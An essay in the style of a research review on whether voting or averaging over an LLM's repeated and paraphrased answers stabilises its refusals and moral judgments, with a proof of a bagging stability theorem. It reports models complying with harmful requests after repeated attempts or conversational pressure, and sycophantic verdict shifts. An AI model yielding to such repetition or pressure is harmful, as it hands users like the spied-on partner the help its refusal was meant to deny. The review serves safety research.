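# Can aggregating a model's answers make its values more stable without changing them?

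## What does it mean to stabilise a model's values without changing them?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Each prediction depends partly on chance and on the exact wording of the query, so a model may refuse a harmful request and then comply with a reworded version of it. Developers can respond by training the model further, or they can aggregate its answers without changing the model. To aggregate, a program runs the model several times, on one query or on variants of it, and combines the answers into one. Statisticians have used this approach to stabilise unreliable predictors for thirty years.

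Suppose someone wants to secretly read a partner's private messages, and a program sends a model the request in five different wordings. The numbers are made up.

| Wording | Chance of refusal | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| How can I read my partner's messages without them knowing? | 0.95 | refused |
| Could you tell me how to see my partner's messages secretly? | 0.95 | refused |
| how can i raed my partners mesages without them knowing | 0.95 | refused |
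| Is there a way of reading my partner's messages unnoticed? | 0.95 | refused |
| List ways to view my partner's messages without their knowledge. | 0.20 | answered |

A majority vote returns a refusal, four to one. A user who typed the fifth wording therefore gets a refusal, though a single run would probably have given them instructions.

### Sampling, perturbing and combining

Part of the variation in the table comes from sampling. At each step the model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours them. If token *i* has score z_i, its probability is proportional to exp(z_i/T). At T = 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities. A low T puts almost all the probability on the top-scoring token, and at T = 0 the software always takes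 that token, which is called greedy decoding.

Lowering the temperature takes less computation than running the model many times, but it can still leave many answers inconsistent. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times per query at a temperature of 0.2, on a task of predicting the emoji that goes with a tweet, and over half the queries still produced inconsistent answers. Greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at every step, may not produce the answer that the model reaches most often. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave PaLM-540B a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Greedy decoding solved 56.5% of them, while the most common answer among 40 samples was right 74.4% of the time.

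The rest of the variation comes from wording. A perturbation is a change to a query that should not change the right answer. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) uses paraphrases ("Which city serves as France's capital?") and typing errors ("What is the capital of Frnace?"). Self-consistency, introduced by Wang and colleagues, samples one fixed prompt many times, so the answers vary only by chance. Test-time augmentation also perturbs the query, so the answers vary with wording as well.

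There are two common ways to combine the results. A vote takes one decision from each run and returns the most frequent. Averaging takes the probability of each possible answer under each wording and computes the mean. In the table, the mean chance of refusal is 0.8, and both methods favour refusing. But the methods can disagree. If three wordings had a refusal chance of 0.6 and two had a chance of 0.05, a vote on the likelier decision for each wording would favour refusing three to two, while the average, 0.38, would favour answering. Both methods also need a short, fixed list of possible answers. A refusal can run to several paragraphs, so a person or a second model first has to sort the responses into "refused" and "answered".

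### Where the method comes from

Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, proposed fitting a predictor to each of many random resamples of a training set, then averaging the predictors' outputs or letting them vote. He called this bagging, for "bootstrap aggregating". On one simulated data set, a vote among 50 decision trees cut the error rate from 29.1% to 19.3%. The gain depended on the predictor being unstable, meaning that its output changes substantially when the training set is resampled. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which barely react to resampling, had the same error rate after bagging as before on all six data sets he tried. In every classification example, voting and averaging probabilities gave practically identical error rates, so the kind of disagreement described above was rare in his data.

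Image recognition engineers applied the idea to finished models, without refitting them on altered training data. They showed a model several crops and mirror images of the same photograph and averaged its predictions. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, note that most papers treated this as a supplementary detail and few examined why it helped. Self-consistency applied aggregation to the reasoning of language models in 2022. Wang and colleagues described it as a "self-ensemble" because it combines many outputs of a single model, while a conventional ensemble combines several models. By 2026, Kozodoi and colleagues were comparing paraphrases, typing errors and altered images, using the same number of model calls for each.

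Almost all of this work concerned questions with a known correct answer. Applying it to values requires deciding what a model's values are.

### Values as dispositions

Asking a model about its values can be misleading, because its answers may not match its behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned items from psychological questionnaires into realistic requests for advice, each with two opposed courses of action. They compared what 25 models recommended with what the same models reported about themselves. Models often endorsed thinking before acting and then advised users to act on impulse. To measure behaviour directly, the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario at a temperature of 1 and recorded the share that favoured a given action, such as the empathetic one. That share is an estimate of the model's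 disposition, meaning how likely it is to give each possible answer.

A disposition towards one sentence is too narrow to count as a value. Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as a latent and stable preference structure that shows in its judgments across diverse contexts. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, measure this consistency by comparing a model's answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations into four languages. They assume that a model must have some consistency of this kind to have a value at all. Together, these accounts give a workable definition of a model's values on some matter as its dispositions over a class of queries that should get the same answer.

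Somebody has to decide which questions belong in the class that should get the same answer. Moore and colleagues point out that a person may oppose euthanasia morally without opposing its legalisation, so two questions on one topic can deserve different answers. Even a paraphrase can change a question's meaning. They checked 657 items on controversial subjects by hand and removed three paraphrases for this reason. One pair asked whether government "should" provide a path to citizenship and whether doing so was its "responsibility". That is a low rate, but GPT-4 wrote those paraphrases and people then reviewed them, and a system that rewrites queries in a fraction of a second has no time for human review.

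The working definition here is behavioural. It resembles narrow dispositionalism, the view that believing or desiring something consists in having suitable dispositions to behave and to form other mental states. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) lists Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus among this view's defenders, and contrasts it with a wide version that adds dispositions to conscious experience. The working definition includes less than either version because it counts only answers.

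So it leaves out motives, reasoning and long-run goals. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that the same output can arise from different internal organisation, so approved outputs alone cannot establish alignment. For example, two models might each refuse the request about the partner's messages four times in five, one because of the breach of privacy and the other because of the word "secretly". Their dispositions over the five wordings could match exactly, yet the models could respond differently to the next request. Zare asks for evidence that dispositions persist under perturbation, under unfamiliar conditions and under changed incentives; aggregating over paraphrases addresses only the first of these. Long-run goals also raise a practical difficulty. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, observe that combining attempts is impractical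 when a model acts in the world, because the world usually cannot be reset between attempts. A program can draft twenty replies to an email and keep the most typical, but it cannot send all twenty before choosing one.

### Three readings of "without changing them"

In the weakest sense, stabilising a model's values without changing them means keeping the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model computes its outputs. Aggregation never alters the weights, which is a real advantage because switching it off restores the original model exactly. But users deal with the combined system, which can lean in ways that the model on its own does not. Shanmugam and colleagues averaged an image classifier's predictions over 30 flipped, cropped and rescaled versions of each picture. Accuracy rose overall, yet for one standard network a little over a third of the labels that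 changed were wrong after the change. The errors followed a pattern even though the weights were the same. Cropping favours small or off-centre objects, so a palace was relabelled as a dome. Similarly, a program that rewrote every harmful request in neutral, tidy prose might push a language model towards answering such requests.

A stricter reading requires the modal answer, the one the model gives most often, to stay the same. Moore and colleagues compute this as the answer with the highest probability after averaging over paraphrases. Taubenfeld and colleagues similarly check only whether a model and the human majority fall on the same side of one half. A vote over enough runs returns the modal answer almost by construction, provided that the runs come from the class of queries that defines the value. For the fifth wording in the table, taken alone, the modal answer is to comply, but the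 vote across all five wordings replaces it with a refusal. This overturns the model's answer if we judge by the fifth wording alone, but enforces its usual answer if we judge by the whole class. The definition of values adopted above favours judging by the whole class, but only if the five wordings really are the same request.

On the strictest reading, the whole distribution of answers stays the same, so a model that refuses 80% of the time must still refuse 80% of the time. Voting fails this test because it pushes 0.8 towards 1. Averaging passes if the output is the number 0.8 itself. If the system must then decide, it can refuse with probability 0.8. This treats every wording equally, but one user in five still receives the instructions. A system that makes decisions therefore cannot both keep the full distribution and make the outcome predictable, unless the model was already certain.

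Whether losing the minority answers matters depends on the query. A safety system's designer would want to remove the one answer in five that helps a user spy on a partner, but variety may be worth keeping when the advice is contested. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that where human annotators split about evenly, a model's repeated answers agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. A vote would remove most of the remaining variety. Taubenfeld and colleagues leave open what an assistant should do when people disagree, though they worry about one model nudging millions of users the same way. Moore and colleagues mention that consistency is the wrong target for a model that has to simulate a varied population.

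### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to describe what averaging removes. Score a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0, and suppose that refusing is right. The expected squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias, or systematic error, is the distance between the average response and the right one. Variance is the spread of individual responses around their own average. The bias-variance decomposition is classically applied to a model trained repeatedly on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead hold one model fixed and vary the prompt and the sampling, which is the version relevant here.

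For one run on a wording picked at random from the five, the average response is 0.8, so bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total of 0.20. Averaging E independent runs divides the variance by E but doesn't change the bias. The second row of the next table shows the same calculation for the fifth wording alone, which has a refusal chance of 0.2.

| Queries | Bias² | Variance | Squared error, one run | Squared error, average of 20 runs | Share of wrong decisions, vote over very many runs |
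|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the five wordings | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Fifth wording only | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.648 | 1 |

The basic conjecture about aggregation is that it removes variance and leaves bias. Hägele and colleagues observed this when they averaged one model's answers to science questions. The conjecture fits averaging best. Breiman proved that averaging over replicates never raises the mean squared error, however poor the predictor. Voting doesn't have this guarantee. He showed that it can make a good classifier nearly optimal, but can also make a poor one worse. The last column has an example of each. On the fifth wording, a single run is wrong 80% of the time and a large vote is always wrong, because the model's occasional refusals were its only correct responses and the vote discards them. Stability also doesn't imply correctness. In *Bagging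 Provides Assumption-free Stability*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) proved that bagging stabilises any procedure with bounded outputs, including ones that are badly wrong.

The two rows describe the same model, so what counts as bias or variance depends on what the procedure varies. Of the 0.16 variance in the first row, 0.07 comes from chance within each wording and 0.09 from differences between wordings. Self-consistency can remove only the 0.07. A user who types the fifth wording and gets a vote over a thousand samples of it will almost always receive the instructions. To remove the other 0.09, the program has to vary the wording too.

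Hägele and colleagues stress that bias exists only relative to an answer someone has fixed as correct. For values, the choice of that answer can be hard to justify. In the emoji experiment, Zhang and colleagues subtracted accuracy from consistency and got gaps of 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 for GPT-4o, which they interpreted as the models being consistently wrong. But the "right" emoji is just the one in the data set, and a sensible reader might well choose another. There is a stronger case for treating refusal to help someone spy on a partner as the correct answer. On euthanasia, variance is as easy to measure as on any other question, but bias is undefined until someone decides which answer is correct.

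## How much do models' refusals and moral judgments vary now?

By late 2026 several groups had measured this variance for refusals, moral verdicts and value preferences. Many report a flip rate, the share of queries on which a model's decision changes across runs or perturbations. Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare, because the chance of seeing at least one change rises with the number of runs. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, its decision will change at least once in about 10% of pairs of runs and about 64% of sets of twenty runs.

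### Refusals

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, without the tricks that attackers add. It answered every request twenty times, using five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests produced responses with different labels.

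Many of these flips are mild. On 88% to 93% of requests, at least 16 of the 20 responses got the same label. Some flips are between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8% when he counted them as compliance.

Temperature accounts for much of the variation. Across five seeds at a fixed temperature, the average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Qwen 2.5 produced identical text in all five greedy runs for only 17.6% of requests, even though greedy decoding is deterministic in principle. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) traces a similar effect to batching. A server processes many queries together, and the mix of queries changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens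 the model picks, and the rest of the response then diverges. In that study, 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped between greedy runs, but flips in opposite directions almost cancelled out.

The judge also adds noise. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 had produced five identical greedy responses, and to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama. A second judge agreed with Haiku on 89.1% of responses from two of the models, a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for those two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against attributing the whole drop to judge error, because the disputed responses are often ones in which the model itself wavered.

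The flips are most common when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By that measure, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, and none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larger models show a similar pattern. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found that perturbations flipped more than 20% of refusals in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for some text requests, such as ransomware notes, but none for executable malware. So the highest flip rates are weak evidence of how a model handles the requests that its developers consider most dangerous.

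Larsen also estimated how many samples a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all twenty runs on 92.5% of requests, three responses on 95.1%, and ten on 97.8%. At temperature 1, a single response matched the five-seed majority only 90.3% of the time. These figures slightly overstate agreement for small samples, because each sample is part of the larger set it is compared with. Still, they suggest that using a twenty-run vote instead of a single response would change the outcome of about one harmful request in thirteen for this model.

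When repeating a request changes the outcome, the new outcome is not always a refusal. Across the four models, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request produced full compliance at least once. Larsen calculates that an attacker who repeated the request would need a median of two attempts to get full compliance. That is alarming for systems that run each request only once, but it also limits what voting can do. A model that takes two attempts on average to comply does so about half the time. So in roughly half of the 454 cases, compliance was at least as common as all other outcomes combined, and there was no majority of refusals for a vote to restore.

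### Moral verdicts

Moral advice gives a model more room to vary because the user's account of events can change in many ways. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model rewrote each post in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or could decline to give a verdict. The rewrites produced 129,156 judgments.

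Three of the rewrites were surface edits, such as deleting a sentence or adding a remark about the weather. Two were point-of-view edits, one telling the story in the third person and the other keeping the first person but removing the forum's jargon. The researchers also changed the format of the question. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed and the share of unedited dilemmas on which three identical runs did not all agree. The last two columns are based on 100 unedited dilemmas per model.

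| Model | Three runs disagree | Surface edit | Point of view | Instructions moved to system prompt | Free-form question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 21% | 69% |
| All | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.5% | 55% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits stay largely within the models' own noise. The comparison is a generous one. The run-to-run column counts a dilemma if any of three verdicts differs, while the surface column compares one new verdict with the usual one. If three runs split two to one on 8.3% of dilemmas, only about 2.8% of individual verdicts depart from the usual one. Surface edits therefore probably do add some variation beyond sampling, though not much.

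Changing a story's point of view clearly shifts verdicts more than noise does. The verdicts tended to move from blaming one party to blaming everyone or no one. Some of this shift may come from the question rather than the story, because the researchers adapted the evaluation prompt to each version. A third-person account may also change what a careful reader infers about the narrator, in which case it isn't strictly a perturbation. Two human reviewers judged that the core conflict was preserved in all 100 rewrites they checked, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such a rewrite can subtly alter who seems responsible.

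As with refusals, verdicts changed most often in unclear cases. Rewriting a dilemma changed 54% of verdicts that no one was at fault, but only 8.9% of verdicts that the other party was at fault. Rewording was also most likely to change a model's verdict on dilemmas where its answers already varied between repeated runs.

The question format had the largest effects. The researchers ran a further 14,400 evaluations in three formats: one asked for an explanation before the verdict, one put the instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and one presented the dilemma with no instructions. A model gave the same verdict in all three formats in only 35.7% of cases. That figure overstates how much verdicts vary in ordinary use. A second model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, a task on which two human annotators agreed for only 66.1% of a sample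 chosen to include many ambiguous replies. The sample of dilemmas also held equal numbers of each verdict, so a far larger share of them had easily changed verdicts than on the forum. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured formats on unedited dilemmas, about 65% of verdicts matched.

The values a model expresses also vary with the length of its answer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred five models' value preferences from short decisions and again from long answers containing five to twenty arguments. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly, and alignment training improved the match modestly. A developer may therefore learn little about the advice a model gives in prose from a vote over its one-word verdicts.

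### Value preferences

Studies of value preferences test whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, as well as whether it repeats them. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four models each question ten times. In one set of questions, the models read short portraits of people and rated on a six-point scale how closely they resembled each person. In the other, they chose between two actions in 1,613 social conflicts. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every rating question but never changed its choice of action. Llama-3-8B changed its answer at least once on 77.5% of the rating questions and 29.3% of the conflicts. The researchers suspect that the number of options explains part of the gap, since even a one-point move on the scale counts as a change.

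Mistral-7B never changed a rating over ten identical runs, but it kept its original rating only about 20% of the time after minor changes to the prompt. Self-consistency samples the same prompt repeatedly, so it would have shown complete agreement and missed this variation.

Models can also be inconsistent when their answers are decisive. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from least to most desirable. They asked 16 model configurations to choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, at temperature 0. A model that prefers a statement to an alternative should also prefer an improved version of the statement to that alternative, so the rate at which it chooses the statement should never fall as the statement improves. On average, 59.5% of the seven-version series met this condition. The highest rate was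 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

This test is demanding because one dip anywhere fails the whole series, and the choices did follow a rising curve fairly closely overall. The models also ordered the versions of a statement correctly when comparing them directly, picking the better of two 97.3% of the time. Most comparisons came out almost entirely one way or the other, so sampling the same comparison a hundred more times would reproduce the inconsistency. Coherence was lowest on religion and personal freedom and highest on the protection of life and species. Ajayi and colleagues link this pattern to disagreement in the texts that models learn from.

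*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's choices imply any ranking. Five models read pairs of short scenarios, each violating one of seven moral principles such as fairness or loyalty, and chose the worse violation. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking can represent its choices. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders, which gave 60 complete sets of choices. In 36 sets (60%), the more probable choices formed a consistent ranking. Only 8 sets (13%) had a consistent ranking in which the model made every choice with a probability of at least 0.9.

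If the 21 choices were made by coin toss, they would form a consistent ranking about once in 416 attempts (7! orderings out of 2²¹ possible outcomes), so 60% shows a good deal of structure. But that structure depends on presentation, since reversing the order of the two scenarios changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets. For four of the five models, this produced clear and nearly identical rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the mildest. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's individual sets. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact, and it suggests that averaging may not reveal a model's stable values. How serious the problem is depends on what is averaged.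 The two orders pose the same question, so a model's disposition should include its answers to both. The six severity levels, however, contain different scenarios, which may deserve different rankings, so an average over them can describe a hierarchy that the model never applies to any actual case.

### Random flips and directional shifts

Aggregation can remove only the part of this variation that cancels out across runs and rewordings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits mostly caused this kind of variation, moving verdicts in opposite directions about equally often. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) likewise found no reliable change in the average choices of four models across 262 paraphrased prompts. The average can stay the same even if many individual choices flip, as long as the flips offset each other.

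Persuasive cues push most verdicts the same way. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line reporting that other people blamed the narrator, the share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. Self-justification by the narrator, which might be expected to reduce blame, raised it by 1.9 points across the whole data set. In one post, for example, a narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious, and three of the four models found no one at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models blamed him.

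A program that paraphrases such a message will carry the cue into every version, so all the answers shift in the same direction, and so does their average. This shift may not be an error. A report that everyone else blamed the narrator might be evidence about what happened, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that their design cannot separate fair updating from susceptibility to rhetoric. Where the shift is an error, as in sycophancy (a tendency to side with the user), it is bias, not variance.

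Question formats can also shift verdicts in one direction. When the format changed, 1,715 verdicts switched from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 switched the other way, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. The sample was split about evenly between dilemmas where the narrator was to blame and dilemmas where they weren't, so random noise should have produced similar numbers in each direction. Polling a model a hundred times in a lenient format will therefore produce a reliably lenient verdict.

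Sustained pressure produces larger shifts. Llama-3-8B changed its choice in 91.9% of the social conflicts set by Du and colleagues after one round of argument from a second copy of itself. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools over long tasks, measures how often a model that first refuses an unsafe request later carries it out. The rate was 10% or lower for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Sampling several replies at the first refusal would have revealed little about this, because the later turns of the conversation led the models to comply.

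Designers can cancel some directional effects if they know about them. Llama-3-8B tended to choose whichever option came second, and kept its original action on only 44.6% of scenarios when Du and colleagues shuffled the options. Repeated sampling in one order would not remove that bias, but showing both orders equally often balances it out. Flattery and social pressure have no equally simple opposite to balance them. A model can also improve on one measure and remain weak on the other. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training models on their own moral arguments made them decisive but easily swayed.

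### Do newer models vary less?

The best evidence that instability is temporary comes from choices about risk. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with an even chance of winning 20 units of play money or nothing. They varied the sure payment from 5 to 15 units to find the amount at which each model was indifferent, then measured how much that amount changed between runs and between versions of the prompt. Across fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the amount generally varied less with each generation, and less in larger models than in smaller ones.

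For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, neither 37 rewordings nor 31 added sentences moved the point by more than a trace, once the researchers had set aside the most divergent fifth of the variants. Claude Opus 5 was less stable. Its indifference point moved by about 0.9 units under the same rewordings, and by 1.5 when the prompt listed all the sure payments together instead of one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its table reports spread, so the larger numbers mean the opposite.)

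Mikaelson and colleagues argue that the newer models are steadier because they apply a single rule, comparing the gamble's expected value, here 10 units, with the sure payment. That comparison gives the same result however the question is worded. In more realistic scenarios, stability also seemed to depend on whether the model could settle on one rule. When a bad outcome had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing, models avoided the gamble and rewording hardly changed their choices. When the scenario left open whether to maximise a quantity or show restraint, small changes in the prompt had several times the effect.

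If that is right, better models should give consistent answers to requests that fall under a clear rule, while their answers to contested cases stay unstable for longer. Larsen's copyright requests and the no-fault verdicts on Reddit dilemmas seem to lack a clear rule. The explanation also shows why stability is a poor measure of good values. In one scenario, an AI system could choose to have a fixed, low share of decisions free of human review, or gamble on a much higher share. In sample responses, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the expected share and took the gamble. Opus 5, the least stable model on the simple gambles, chose the option with tighter oversight because it reasoned that autonomy was the wrong thing to maximise.

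Evidence from moral questions is thinner and more mixed. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other recent models each gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, but with so few pairs the true rate could be about 20 points away. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) repeated a set of judgments about persuasive arguments three times and found GPT-5.5 slightly less consistent than the much older GPT-4o-mini. Ajayi and colleagues found that larger models aren't necessarily more coherent, since GPT-5.4 scored below the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Turning on reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%. But four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas.

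Some results on small models are therefore more likely than others to hold for frontier models. Larsen limits his conclusions to models of 7 to 12 billion weights, and Du and colleagues are similarly cautious. Their flip rates for repeated runs are probably higher than a current frontier model would show on a clear-cut request. Sensitivity to wording and format is less likely to disappear as repeated runs become more consistent. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when Reddit dilemmas were repeated, but it changed the most verdicts (39%) when the instructions moved to the system prompt.

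More recently, Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions, although its predecessor, Opus 5, had refused none. Opus 5.5 refused the scenario about AI autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A safety filter returned the refusals as codes, without reasons, so the cause may lie partly outside the model. A program that gave both orders equal weight would record a refusal rate of 45%, close enough to half that a majority vote over a few runs could produce either a refusal or an answer.

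## What does the stability theory of bagging guarantee, and does it apply to prompts?

Flip rates describe particular models on particular queries, and the next model may behave differently. Soloff and colleagues proved a stability guarantee for bagging that does not depend on the model. It concerns procedures that learn from a data set, where one record among hundreds can sometimes determine a prediction. Similarly, one stray sentence in a prompt can determine whether a model refuses. The mathematics applies to sentences with little change, but the resulting guarantee is weak for a message of ordinary length.

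### The theorem

Bagging can be applied to any procedure that takes n items and returns a number between 0 and 1. It runs the procedure on many random selections of the items, called bags, and averages the outputs. Its stability depends on how far this average moves when one item is removed and the whole process is repeated with the other n − 1. The bagged procedure is (ε, δ)-stable if, whatever the n items are, at most a share δ of them would each move the average by more than ε when removed.

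The strength of the guarantee depends on how the program draws the bags. Let p be the probability that a bag includes a given item. Let q be minus the covariance between the events that a bag includes one item and that it includes another, so q is positive when items crowd each other out. Subbagging, which keeps m of the n items, has p = m/n and a small positive q, equal to p(1 − p)/(n − 1). If the program instead tosses a separate coin for each item, q is zero. Soloff and colleagues' main result, Theorem 8, is that bagging is (ε, δ)-stable whenever

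δε² ≥ (1/4n) · ( p/(1 − p) + q/(1 − p)² )

For subbagging, the right-hand side simplifies to p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p)). This bound doesn't depend on the procedure, and it holds even if an adversary chose the items. The theorem requires only outputs between 0 and 1 and an average over all possible bags. The guarantee gets stronger as n grows and as the bags shrink.

Soloff and colleagues checked the result in simulations. With 500 records and 200 variables, ordinary logistic regression was far less stable than the bound requires, while the subbagged version met the bound. With 1,000 records, ordinary logistic regression was already stable, and subbagging made little difference.

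### Why it holds

The proof is short when q = 0. Let Y be the output on a random bag and ŷ its average over all bags. Let Iᵢ equal 1 if the bag includes item i and 0 if it doesn't. Removing item i leaves exactly the bags with Iᵢ = 0, so the new average, ŷ₋ᵢ, satisfies

(1 − p) ŷ₋ᵢ = E[Y(1 − Iᵢ)] = ŷ − E[Y Iᵢ]

Subtracting both sides from (1 − p)ŷ gives (1 − p)(ŷ − ŷ₋ᵢ) = E[Y Iᵢ] − pŷ, and the right-hand side is the covariance of Y and Iᵢ. Therefore

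ŷ − ŷ₋ᵢ = Cov(Y, Iᵢ) / (1 − p)

So an item can move the average only to the extent that its presence in a bag goes along with a higher or lower output. A single output cannot covary strongly with a large number of unrelated events. Because q = 0, the indicators Iᵢ are uncorrelated, and each has variance p(1 − p). By Bessel's inequality, the squared covariances of Y with the indicators, each divided by p(1 − p), add up to no more than the variance of Y. (Similarly, the squared components of a vector along perpendicular axes cannot add up to more than its squared length.) Since Y lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4. Hence

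Σ (ŷ − ŷ₋ᵢ)² ≤ p / (4(1 − p))

Markov's inequality finishes the proof. If more than a share δ of the n items moved the average by more than ε, the sum on the left would exceed nδε². That cannot happen when nδε² is at least p/(4(1 − p)), which is the theorem's condition with q = 0. A positive q makes the indicators slightly correlated and adds the second term. The limit on the sum does not grow with n, so a typical item can move the average less when there are more items.

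### From data sets to prompts

The proof does not require the procedure to learn anything, so the items can be parts of a prompt, such as sentences, retrieved documents or worked examples, and the output can be the model's probability of refusing. For each bag, the program keeps the core question, deletes a random selection of the other parts and runs the model. It then averages the results. Random token sampling is not a problem, because the results are averaged over that too.

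This step extends the theorem, which Soloff and colleagues state only for learning from data. In *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, Barber and Samworth (2026) bound the effect of averaging more generally, for any function with outputs between 0 and 1, any kind of perturbation and any way of generating the variants. They note that the "data" can be any input to an algorithm, though they do not discuss prompts. The closest practical precedent is *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, in which Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) randomly mask parts of the input to trained classifiers, including language models, and average the predictions without retraining. Their purpose was to make explanations of a prediction reliable, but the averaging is the same.

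Soloff and colleagues assume that the sampling treats all items symmetrically, so a bag containing sentences 3, 8 and 12 may present them as 12, 3 and 8. Such reordering is harmless for many data sets but can make a story in a prompt unintelligible. This can be fixed by attaching each sentence's position to it and having the program sort the sentences before running the model. The sorting is then part of the procedure, and the theorem places no restriction on the procedure.

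Barber and Samworth also allow items to have different chances of inclusion, but the bound on the average squared change then depends on the largest value of p/(1 − p) among the parts, where p is a part's chance of being kept. If a program independently keeps one important sentence 90% of the time and each of the others 50% of the time, the bound is nine times as large as it would be if every sentence were kept 50% of the time. The designer would do better to treat the important sentence as part of the core question, although the guarantee then no longer covers its removal. Deleting text in blocks also loosens the bound. If the program keeps or drops whole paragraphs of five sentences, a 20-sentence message has the same bound as one with only four parts.

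### How strong is the guarantee for a real prompt?

The table applies the subbagging formula to one long prompt and one short one.

| Parts in the prompt | Parts kept in each bag | p | δ | Guaranteed ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.10 | none |

With 500 parts, at most 25 could individually move the refusal probability by more than 0.10. This guarantee is useful if the parts are retrieved passages or worked examples, since a program can often drop half of those without changing what the user is asking.

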